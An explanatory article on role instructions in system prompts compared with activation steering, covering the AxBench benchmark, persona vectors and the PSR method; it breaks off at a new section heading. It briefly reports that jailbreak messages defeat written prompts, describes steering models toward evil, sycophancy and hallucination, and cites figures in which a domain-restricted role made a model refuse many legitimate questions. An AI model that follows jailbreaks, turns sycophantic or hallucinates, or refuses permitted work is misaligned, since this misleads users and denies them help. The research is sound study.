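# Role instructions in system prompts as a way to control the attributes of a language model

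## What a role instruction is and how its success is measured

A role instruction is a sentence that tells a language model who or what to be, for example "You are a helpful math tutor." Developers usually put it in the system prompt, which is text they write before the conversation and the model treats as standing instructions. The role instruction is meant to give the output some attribute, such as a tone, a personality trait, a political stance, a reading level, or a level of skill. The character it describes is called the persona, and a persona can have several attributes at once.

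Role instructions range from a few words to a page. Google's *Text generation* gives the example "You are a cat. Your name is Neko." A longer example in Google's *Use system instructions* describes a music historian with an upbeat tone and supplies a fixed reply for any question that is not about music. An example from Anthropic describes a company chatbot called AcmeBot and lists its duties and rules. The most useful examples for research are very plain. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair "You are an AI assistant" and "You are an emotional AI assistant". The two sentences differ by one word, so any difference between the answers comes from that word (or from chance, if the model picks its words at random).

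Researchers also use role instructions as a baseline for other methods. Several newer methods give a model an attribute by altering its internal computations, and researchers usually try to show that such a method is worthwhile by showing that it outperforms a written instruction. The strength of this evidence depends on which instruction they wrote and how they scored the answers.

### How the sentence reaches the answer

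A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Everything that comes before the next token is the context: the system prompt, the user's question, and whatever the model has written of its answer so far. From the context the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

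p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives the example "The dog jumped over the ...", for which a model might give "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how random the draw is. It adds the chosen token to the context and runs the computation again.

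A role instruction changes only the model's context. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) writes the model as a function f that computes the next token from the context c and the tokens written so far. Prompting for an emotion replaces c with p + c, where p is the instruction. The function, the model's weights, and the rule for picking tokens stay the same.

As an invented example, suppose an answer about a stained shirt could open with "Blot", "First" or "Oh", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Suppose that putting "You are an emotional AI assistant" in front changes the logits to 1, 1 and 2. "Oh" then rises to 58%, and the other two fall to 21% each. The role instruction is only part of the context, and the rest grows as the model writes. If the model writes "Oh", that word makes more emotional words likely. If it writes "Blot", the context contains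 the start of a matter-of-fact answer, which makes emotional words less likely.

A role instruction also can't set the strength of an attribute numerically. *Sparks of Rationality* varies the strength of an emotion by inserting adverbs, as in "pretend that you are *highly* feeling anger", but no rule converts "highly" into a shift of a given size in the logits.

### Two habits from post-training

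All of this would hold for a model that has completed only its first round of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, point out that this training already enables a model to play many characters by predicting what each might say. Developers then put the model through post-training, a mixture of example conversations, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and training against a written specification. This produces the default assistant, the helpful and articulate character that appears when nobody has set a role. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that post-training selects and refines this character from the many the model had learned to simulate. If they are right, a role instruction is a request for a different one of those characters.

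Post-training also gives the system prompt its authority. OpenAI tells developers that its models prioritize a developer's message over a user's, and Google's *Set system instructions* describes the same priority for system instructions over the user's prompt. Without such training, a model would continue "You are a cat" as text instead of following it as an instruction.

Following the system prompt and acting as the default assistant usually lead to the same behavior. A model told to be a Python expert, for example, can remain helpful and articulate. The two conflict when the role requires the model to be less knowledgeable or less accommodating than usual. In an example from *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model given the role of a six-year-old is asked about the melting point of iron and answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. Lu and colleagues observed a milder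 conflict with roles close to the assistant's own, such as lawyer, where the models offered legal advice but still described themselves as language models.

### What the providers advise

Anthropic now recommends roles less strongly than it once did. An older page of its documentation called role prompting the most powerful way to use a system prompt and said a role could significantly improve performance in legal and financial work. By November 2025, Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* was calling heavy-handed role prompting often unnecessary and warning that an overly specific role can make the model less helpful. It suggested asking for an analysis that focuses on risk tolerance and long-term growth instead of writing "You are a financial advisor". The current guide, *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, takes a middle position. It says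 that a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone, and that even one sentence makes a difference. It ranks worked examples among the most reliable ways to steer tone, but does not say the same of roles.

OpenAI recommends dividing a developer message into four parts, identity, instructions, examples and context, with the role in the identity part. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reported that role definitions, which some developers had come to regard as outdated, returned to the top of the company's recommended prompt with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the newest of these guides, developers can tune the tone of GPT-6.2 Astra from professional colleague to conversational assistant. But the guide's sample prompt for a "collaborator and thought partner" consists of writing rules, such as to use the user's own terminology and to put the key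 points first, and assigns no character.

Google warns of the opposite failure, that Gemini 3 will sometimes ignore other instructions to maintain an assigned persona. None of the three companies provides measurements with its advice on roles, so the advice is best read as practical experience with particular models. Still, it suggests that the right amount of role prompting differs between models and between generations of the same model.

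### Three levels of control

Prompting requires less access to a model than other ways of changing its character. Anyone who can send text to a model can write a role instruction, including customers of companies that keep their models' weights secret, and the instruction only adds a few tokens of context each time the model runs. In his 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert ranks prompting lowest in both effect and effort among the ways to change a model's character. He says it "gets shockingly far, but not stable".

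Decoding-time control changes the logits after the model has computed them and before the software picks a token. Kim and colleagues, for instance, run a small model under each of their two prompts, take the difference between the two sets of logits, and add a multiple of it to the logits of a larger model. Dong and colleagues do something similar within a single model, and changing the multiple lets them adjust the strength of the effect numerically, which a written instruction doesn't allow. Anyone using this method must be able to read the logits for the whole vocabulary at every step and choose the token themselves. If the method uses two models, both must divide text into the same tokens. These requirements can be met by running an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) on one's own hardware, but generally not by customers of a closed model. OpenAI, for example, tells developers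 who move to GPT-6.2 to drop the request settings that used to return even a few of the top token probabilities. Dong and colleagues tested only open-weight models because of such limits.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute and pass on while it processes a text. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that goes with an attribute, often by averaging the activations over texts that show the attribute and subtracting the average over texts that do not. They multiply the resulting steering vector by a coefficient that sets its strength and add it to the activations while the model writes. This requires access to the model's internals while it runs and a preparatory step to find the vector. Dong and colleagues consider these requirements a high barrier and add that steering vectors often generalise poorly, though they are promoting a rival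 method.

These levels overlap, because Kim and colleagues' method itself uses a role instruction. If "You are an emotional AI assistant" makes the small model gush when the user wanted warmth, the difference in logits carries the gushing into the larger model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs of prompts may fail to capture some attributes.

### Which prompt is the baseline?

A baseline is the simple method that a new method has to beat. Prompting is the obvious baseline here because a developer would try it first. If a one-sentence prompt produces the attribute, nobody needs to compute steering vectors or run a model several times per token.

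"Prompting" can mean anything from a bare role of about six words to a prompt that follows OpenAI's four-part plan, with rules and several sample answers. Between these extremes, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) uses two sentences, which tell the model to respond "as if you are feeling [emotion]" and to express the emotion clearly. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) begins its prompt with "You are an expert at writing text to express {*emotion*}" and then gives the model full authority to do so.

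Dong and colleagues argue that a phrase like "act like a child" is shorthand, and that no user can be expected to write out every constraint it implies. This is a fair point about users, but a researcher setting a baseline can write out many of the constraints, such as short sentences, no decimals, and some wrong guesses. A method that beats "act like a child" may not beat a prompt that lists them. Researchers also often put more effort into tuning the method than into wording the prompt. *Sparks of Rationality* tunes its steering settings to balance the strength of the emotion against the quality of the text, and a fair comparison would spend similar effort on the prompt.

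Some comparisons don't include a role instruction. In their main test of generated answers, Kim and colleagues compare Drift with five other methods, none of which is simply the same model with the wanted attributes in its system prompt. They built Drift because people struggle to put their preferences into words. But Drift itself estimates which adjectives, such as "concise", describe the answers a user likes, and those adjectives could have been put in a role instruction.

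### Four ways for an answer to fail

Here are four invented answers to the question "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" from a model given the role "You are an emotional AI assistant."

| Answer | Shows emotion | Makes sense | Addresses the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse it in cold water." | no | yes | yes |
| "Oh the wine, the white, my heart, weeping shirt, so so so weeping." | yes | no | barely |
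| "Oh, I could cry for you! I hope somebody gave you a hug." | yes | yes | no |
| "Oh no, not the white shirt! Quick, blot it, salt it, rinse it cold. You can save it!" | yes | yes | yes |

The first column of verdicts covers attribute expression, meaning how strongly the wanted attribute shows. The second covers coherence, meaning whether the answer makes sense as language and as a reply. The last covers relevance, meaning whether the answer addresses the question. The third answer is good English and a natural thing for a friend to say, but it isn't relevant because it doesn't help remove the stain from the shirt.

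An attribute-consistent model keeps the attribute throughout an answer, across different questions and across turns, so a researcher who asks only one question per conversation cannot tell whether a model is consistent. Suppose the model gives the fourth answer, the user asks "What if it's silk?", and the model replies "Use cool water and a mild detergent." The model has lost the attribute after one turn. A model is also inconsistent if it is emotional about the shirt but flat about a tax form.

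Each criterion needs its own score because improving one can worsen another. *Right Token, Right Time* reports this on emotion and toxicity tasks, where prompting alone did not shift the behaviour consistently, while steering at full strength produced the attribute but made the text drift off topic. Dong and colleagues gave models a role confined to one field, such as medical assistant, and counted how often the models refused questions from outside it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, refused 18% of these questions with ordinary prompting and 81% at the highest strength of their decoding method. Over the same range, the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 99% to 44%. Dong and colleagues write that acceptance stayed stable or rose, but their table contradicts this.

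### Who does the scoring

Some attributes can be measured mechanically. Dong and colleagues check reading level with readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length, and they check a "low-skill student" role by counting how many maths problems the model gets right. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* runs the answers to 50 questions through a small classifier that rates six emotions from 0 to 1, and counts an answer as a success if the requested emotion scores above 0.5. These measures are easy to run and repeatable, but they are so narrow that the weeping-shirt answer would probably pass the emotion classifier.

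For most attributes, researchers use a judge model, which is a language model that scores other models' answers. They give it the question, the answer and a rubric, and it returns a label or a number. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini sort answers into fully role-playing, somewhat role-playing and not role-playing. The result depends heavily on the rubric. Under theirs, an answer in flawless pirate dialect that mentions being an AI counts only as "somewhat" role-playing, which is sensible for a study of identity but would be odd for a study of tone. *Right Token, Right Time* uses a judge to assess quality alone, so the judge compares two answers under the instruction "Do NOT reward or penalize tone, safety, or style differences" unless those differences make an answer less helpful or harder to understand.

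That instruction points to the main weakness of judge models. A judge is also a prompted language model, and its output depends on everything in the answer, including properties that the rubric excludes. It may give a longer or more polished answer a higher score for humour even if the answer isn't funnier. It may also score an answer that announces "I am feeling so emotional about this" higher than one that is quietly moving. The order in which the judge reads two answers can matter too. Telling the judge to ignore these things may not work, because that instruction is also a prompt and can fail in the same way as a role instruction.

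Researchers can swap the order of the answers, have people rate a sample, or add a second scorer of a different kind. The second scorer helps only if it is independent. Kim and colleagues report that Drift, running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, beat the unmodified model in 61% of comparisons according to a reward model (a network trained to predict preferences) and in 63% according to a GPT-based judge. These two scores are not independent, because the reward model learned its preferences from labels that GPT-4, a model from the same family as the judge, wrote while playing invented personas. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the larger problem that finding out whether an answer suits a person requires going back to ask that person, and they know of no benchmark that does so reproducibly.

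## Prompts against activation methods on the AxBench benchmark

AxBench tests how well prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering make a language model bring a given concept into its answers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AXBENCH* because earlier tests of steering had compared only a few methods on very small tasks. On average, prompting beat every other method they tried, and it beat most steering methods by a wide margin. Researchers have since developed steering methods that match or beat the same prompts on some models, so the original ranking is out of date.

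### How an answer gets its score

A concept in AxBench is a short description, such as "references to academic papers and their formatting". Wu and colleagues used two open-weight models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and drew 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. For every concept, they sampled ten everyday instructions from a public collection. The model replied to each instruction in up to 128 tokens while one of the methods steered it towards the concept.

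A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept was present and fit in naturally, for relevance to the instruction, and for fluency. Wu and colleagues wrote a separate judging prompt for each score. When they tried a single prompt for all three, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction.

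The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, where c, r and f stand for concept, relevance and fluency:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any of them is 0, the overall score is 0. The harmonic mean punishes a weak subscore much more than an ordinary average does:

| Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
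| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.00 |

The bottom row is a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept. It gets the same score as gibberish.

In examples from Wu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B had to explain natural selection while expressing "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With a prompt, the model compared nature to a sculptor and then explained how birds' beaks evolve. The judge gave this answer 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. With one of the steering methods, the model opened with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the participants' enthusiasm, as if describing an organized event. The judge gave that answer 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2.

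### The rival methods

Most of the methods compared with prompting are trained on examples. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that contain it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers.

*Difference-in-means* is the simple recipe for a steering vector described earlier, which subtracts one average of activations from another.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few directions at a time, called features, from a large dictionary. It learns without labels, and a language model then describes what each feature seems to represent. Researchers steer with a feature by adding its direction to the activations. AxBench's concepts are descriptions of such features, so every concept came with a matching feature for steering.

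*ReFT-r1*, Wu and colleagues' own method, also adds a single direction, but finds it by training. The training makes the example answers more probable when the direction is added, and makes the direction useful for detecting the concept in a text.

*Fine-tuning* means training the model further on the example answers. Full fine-tuning updates all of the weights, while LoRA trains a small add-on to them. LoReFT leaves the weights unchanged and trains small edits to the activations at four layers. This makes it close to a steering method, although AxBench counts it as fine-tuning.

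### The original results

| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference-in-means | Sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
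| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

Although prompting doesn't act on any particular layer, its scores differ slightly between two layers of the same model because each layer has its own list of concepts.

Nearly all of prompting's lead over LoReFT comes from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, both methods score about 0.71. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting rises to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77, while ReFT-r1 gets slightly worse. This is probably because a prompt works through the model's ability to follow instructions, which was better in the larger model, while a fixed vector makes less use of that ability. However, two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

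Difference-in-means vectors recognise a concept in text accurately but are a poor way to make a model write about it. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues measured how reliably each method ranks texts that contain a concept above texts that don't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Difference-in-means scored 0.942, slightly ahead of a prompted judge at 0.929.

### Turning up the strength

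AxBench calls the coefficient on a steering vector the steering factor. Wu and colleagues found that, for every steering method, relevance falls steadily as the factor increases. The concept score mostly rises with the factor at later layers, but at earlier layers it rises and then falls because the model eventually stops producing anything recognisable.

ReFT-r1's attempts at the natural selection question show how narrow the useful range can be. At a factor of 0.2, the model wrote a good explanation based on children in a playground, and the judge gave it 0 for concept. At 1.0 it described a meadow full of colourful birds and got 1 for both concept and relevance. At 1.2 it wrote about picnics, laughter and gentle breezes, and natural selection had disappeared. (The paper prints a relevance score of 2 beside this last answer but captions it as irrelevant. All three of its scores match those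 of the playground answer, so they look like a copying error.)

Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors for each concept, chose the best using half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half. This helps the steering methods, since the same judge picks the factor and marks the final answers, while the prompt gets no such tuning. Prompting still scored higher, which makes the result more convincing. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) similarly criticises earlier steering benchmarks for not testing whether a method stays reliable at one fixed setting. A developer using a single factor for everything would probably see lower steering scores than those in AxBench.

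### A strong prompt and an unusual task

The prompts in AxBench are much more elaborate than "You are an emotional AI assistant". Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write one for each concept, with the instruction that the target model should mention the concept even where it seems out of context. The prompt for positive sentiments is about 80 words long. It tells the model to weave the concept into every reply and outlines how to respond if the user asks about the weather or work. It doesn't assign the model a role, and it comes directly before the user's instruction, not in a system prompt.

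The average score of 0.894 is for detailed, custom-written instructions. AxBench doesn't test a one-line role, which could well score lower, so citing the benchmark to defend role instructions may overstate how well a bare role works.

Most of the concepts are also unlike the attributes that people usually want from a role. Wu and colleagues list a sample of ten, which includes references to rental services, C/C++ syntax, layout attributes in interface design, and biographical information about a person, but no tone or personality trait. About two thirds of the full set belong to ordinary text and most of the rest to computer code. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

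Mentioning a concept such as rental equipment, as AxBench requires, is harder than changing tone because it takes up space and pulls the answer off topic, whereas a model can explain natural selection formally without leaving anything out. But the concept is easier to prompt for, since the prompt can simply name it, while a trait such as "warm but not gushing" is difficult to put into words. Because of these differences, AxBench can't settle whether prompts or vectors are better for giving a model a personality.

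### Why the winner scores under half the maximum

Prompting's average score of 0.894 is less than half the maximum of 2. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) gives the subscores for the layer-20 concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, prompted answers averaged 0.72 for concept, 1.76 for relevance and 1.07 for fluency. On Gemma-2-9B, the averages were 1.06, 1.86 and 1.13.

Prompting's main weakness on the small model was therefore that the concept often failed to appear. Concept scores are whole numbers, so every answer that scores above 0 gets at least 1. An average of 0.72 means that at least 28% of the answers scored 0 for concept, and each of those also scored 0 overall. The larger model improved mostly on the concept score, which fits the idea that it was better at following the instruction.

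Fluency limited every method's overall score by about the same amount. In Heyman and Vandeputte's results, it stays between 0.94 and 1.13 for prompting and for all eight of their steering variants. An answer with a fluency of 1 can't score above 1.5 overall. The judge seems to be strict about fluency. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) prints an answer from a model steered towards alcohol, which gives the French for "good evening" and then advises the reader to drink responsibly. The judge gave it 1 for fluency, although it is in good English.

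The judge, GPT-4o mini, also makes obvious mistakes about concepts. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards Spain, it wrote a code example that printed "Hola mundo" and included a comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for concept. In a small trial with Danish students, they found signs that people rate some answers more generously than the judge does, but no clear evidence that the judge is biased towards any method. If the errors affect all methods equally, the absolute scores are too low but the ranking is still sound.

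### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders did so badly in AxBench that some researchers suspected the feature labels were wrong. If a feature labelled "baseball" represents team sports in general, steering with it will produce text about the wrong concept, and the judge will give it a low score.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by relabelling the features with the topic tags that users add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A feature that was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They kept the 50 best matches, tuned the strength for each feature, and steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32. On several forums the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (roughly 0.6), while the original features scored less than 0.2.

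In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, sparse autoencoder features still scored below prompting, although they write in their subtitle that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". Prompting also improved in these tests, perhaps because "baseball" is easier for a model to understand than a long automatic description. On the concept score alone, the features scored nearly as high as the prompts. The remaining gap came mostly from damage to the rest of the answer, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as an exercise in "controlled damage".

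The comparison with the original scores is also rough, because they used different concepts and layers and kept only the features that matched a tag well. The same procedure didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well. Still, an independent result supports the same conclusion. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a score of 0.546 that Arad and colleagues reached on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 by choosing features more carefully, compared with 0.191 for Wu and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders are evidently better steering tools than AxBench first suggested, but on this benchmark they still score well below a good prompt.

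Jørgensen and Hansen also call the prompting baseline arguably unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That complaint is reasonable for somebody studying how models represent concepts, but a developer who only wants the model to show the attribute has no reason to ignore the training.

### Steering methods that caught up

Several newer methods have improved on ReFT-r1 by training the steering vector differently. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual training suits the task poorly because it raises the probability of an answer that contains the concept but does nothing to lower the probability of the ordinary answer, which the model is much more likely to give. For instance, a model asked about programming is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

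Their method, called RePS, trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction. Let y_c be the answer with the concept and y the ordinary one, with lengths |y_c| and |y| in tokens. With the vector added, training increases the quantity

Δ = β · log p(y_c) / |y_c| − log p(y) / |y|

so the answer with the concept becomes more probable and the ordinary answer less so. The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model finds y_c much less likely than y, which puts more effort into the concepts that the model resists most. The training also includes the reverse case. It removes the vector's direction from the activations and teaches the model to prefer the ordinary answer, so the same vector can be used to suppress a concept.

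*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, a copy of Gemma with some of the later layers removed, to produce the steering vectors. This network takes as input a written description of the concept and the main model's activations for the current question, and outputs a vector for that combination. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, PSR, is trained to imitate the changes that a successful prompt makes to the activations.

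These are the scores for the layer-20 concepts:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS with a single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| RePS with LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer, concepts seen in training | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR at all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer matches prompting only on concepts it was trained on, which numbered up to 16,000. On new concepts it scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. HyperSteer's scores are impressive for a steering method with no examples of the concept, but a developer who thinks of a new attribute can write a prompt for it immediately and, on these figures, get a better result.

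PSR beats prompting on both models. On Gemma-2-2B, it puts the concept into more answers than prompting does (a concept score of 1.06 against 0.72) but strays from the question more often (a relevance score of 1.43 against 1.76). Its overall score is still higher because the harmonic mean depends most on the weakest subscore, which was concept. A user who cared more about getting the question answered might prefer the prompted model.

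The trained methods have another advantage because they learn from dozens of answers per concept written by GPT-4o mini, which also acts as the judge. If GPT-4o mini gives higher scores to answers that work in a concept the way its own do, these methods will benefit. The prompted Gemma model is given none of these answers, so a closer comparison would include some in its prompt as examples.

The method of Bao and colleagues also beats prompting on some models and falls behind it on others. It adds a vector at only a few tokens of the user's prompt and does not intervene while the model generates its response. Their best version scored 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B, below prompting, but 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, where prompting scored 1.060 on a reduced set of 100 concepts.

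### Costs outside the main score

Bao and colleagues also measured how each method affects a model's other abilities, by giving models school maths problems while steering them towards an unrelated concept. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of the problems without steering, 93% with a prompt, 79% with their vector, and 7% with a conventional vector, which acts on every token. The maths prompts were about 1,000 tokens long. Prompting also had the better overall steering score on them, 1.47 against 1.08, so their vector's small lead on Qwen didn't carry over to these longer inputs.

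Prompts did worst when the user's message conflicted with them. Bao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini add requirements to the user's instructions that would prevent the concept from appearing in the answer, and prompting was the least robust of the methods they compared. When the aim was instead to keep a concept out of the answer, Wu, Yu and colleagues found that jailbreaking attacks, which are messages designed to make a model ignore its instructions, often defeated the written prompt but not the RePS vectors. A user's message can contradict a prompt because both are text in the same context, but it can't remove a vector that the developer adds to the activations.

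## Personality traits and what a prompt does inside the model

AxBench largely leaves out personality traits, which researchers often steer with persona vectors. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced these vectors. They are made from role instructions, so testing a persona vector against a role instruction compares a prompt with a compressed record of how similar prompts affected the model.

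### From role instructions to a vector

For each trait, Chen and colleagues use 20 questions that tend to bring it out and five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used for six traits. For humour, one prompt begins "You are a Humorous assistant." and asks for jokes and puns. The other begins "You are a helpful assistant." and tells the model to stay serious and avoid jokes.

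The model answers every question under every prompt, and a judge model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Researchers then discard the answers that didn't follow the prompt. *Neural Transparency* (2025) repeated the procedure on the small model Llama-3.2-3B and generated 400 answers. It kept answers to trait prompts only if they were rated above 50, and answers to opposite prompts only if they were rated below 50.

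For each remaining answer, the researchers average the activations at one layer over all the answer's tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the two group averages:

v = mean(h | trait prompts) − mean(h | opposite prompts)

To use a trait vector v without any role instruction, researchers add α·v to the model's activations at every token of a new answer, where α is the strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports on ten vectors for the Big Five, the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. For nine of the ten, a linear function of α explained more than 94% of the variation in the measured trait.

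### What the vector inherits

A persona vector can only capture what the prompted answers had in common. If "You are a Humorous assistant." produces puns when the user wanted dry wit, the vector will point towards puns, and a larger α will produce more of them. The opposite prompts forbid jokes, so the humour vector runs from enforced seriousness, rather than the model's ordinary manner, to joking.

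The wording of the prompts used to make a vector also affects how well it works. *PERSONA* (2026) steered Llama-3-8B and scored the results on PersonalityBench. Vectors made from prompts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9.60, while the "Simple Prompt" baseline scored 8.39. When a much smaller Qwen model wrote the prompts, the vectors' score fell to 8.93, which removed more than half of their lead. So part of the vectors' advantage came from better prompt writing. The natural baseline for a vector made from Claude's prompts is the same prompts given directly to the model.

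Other personality results are less favourable to vectors. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found that directions for the Big Five detect traits well but are less effective at producing them. Difference-in-means vectors showed the same pattern in AxBench.

### Measuring a prompt's effect

Heyman and Vandeputte designed PSR, the method that beat prompting on AxBench, by first measuring what a prompt does to the activations. They take an answer that a model wrote under an instruction and run the model over it twice, once with the instruction in the context and once without. The answer is the same in both runs, so any difference at a token comes from the instruction:

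Δ_i = h_i (with the instruction) − h_i (without it)

For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, this difference is large at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic, and close to zero at many other tokens. In one example, a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial, and the model replies that it wholeheartedly shares the sentiment. The model could have disagreed at the start of that sentence, but by the middle of the word "wholeheartedly", the instruction has little left to influence.

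The way a model reads its context suggests why the effect is so uneven. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query q from the current token, and a key k_j and a value v_j from each available token j. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d) v_j / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the keys. The tokens of a role instruction are among the tokens j, and their weight depends on q, which changes with every token the model writes. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token, so a vector strong enough to have a useful effect at the important tokens also disturbs all the others.

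Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how much each layer adds to the prompt's effect, and compared the results with the layers that Chen and colleagues had found best for persona vectors. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the best layer for the persona vector was either the last one that added strongly to the prompt's effect or the one right after it.

### A coefficient for each token

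PSR stands for "prompt steering replacement". It still adds a single direction z to the activations, but it computes a separate coefficient for each token from that token's own activations:

h'_i = h_i + α · λ(h_i) · z, where λ(h_i) = max(0, w·h_i + b)

The weights w and the number b are learned. If w·h_i + b were 2.5 for a token at the start of a sentence and −1 for a token in the middle of a word, PSR would add 2.5αz at the first token and nothing at the second. The user can still change α to strengthen or weaken the whole effect.

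In the version that works best for personality, training adjusts z, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. One variant steers a single layer, and another steers every layer, with separate z, w and b for each.

Heyman and Vandeputte generated 1,000 answers per trait under the trait prompts and trained PSR only on those that scored at least half marks for both the trait and coherence. They point out that this filtering may allow PSR to surpass the prompt it imitates. In the comparison, the prompted answers are unfiltered, so all of the failures count. A developer could filter them in a similar way by generating several answers and keeping the best. The same judges filtered the training answers and scored the final ones, which could also favour PSR.

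### Trait scores at equal coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte tested three traits that developers normally try to prevent: being evil, being sycophantic and hallucinating, meaning making up facts. For each trait, they sampled ten answers to each of 20 new questions. For a fair comparison, they adjusted α until the steered answers were as coherent on average as the prompted ones. These are the average trait scores out of 100:

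| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference-in-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

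The ordinary persona vector does far worse than the prompt on all three models. Its trait scores rise to 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8 if one accepts a coherence of 80 out of 100, which is lower than that of the prompted answers. A study that reports trait scores without coherence could therefore make the same vector look either useless or competitive.

All-layer PSR beats the prompt by about one point on the two Llama models and by 12 points on Qwen. The filtering may explain much of the gap on Qwen, because the prompt often failed to produce the trait there and PSR was not trained on those failures.

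The token-specific coefficient helps when steering at a single layer, where it scores 9 to 25 points higher than a constant vector trained in the same way. It makes little difference when steering at every layer. There, constant vectors do better on one model, worse on another, and about the same on the third, although they seem more likely to damage the text when α is too high.

Later layers appear to correct for the effect of a constant steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the distance between steered and prompted activations. Right after a single constant vector was added, this distance was larger than it was without steering, but a few layers later it was smaller. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, all-layer PSR produced activations closer to those of the original prompt from layer 10 onwards than a reworded prompt for the same trait did. Prompting can therefore be accurately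 described as an intervention that varies by token, but a steering method can match its results without building in that variation.

### Adding a vector to a prompt

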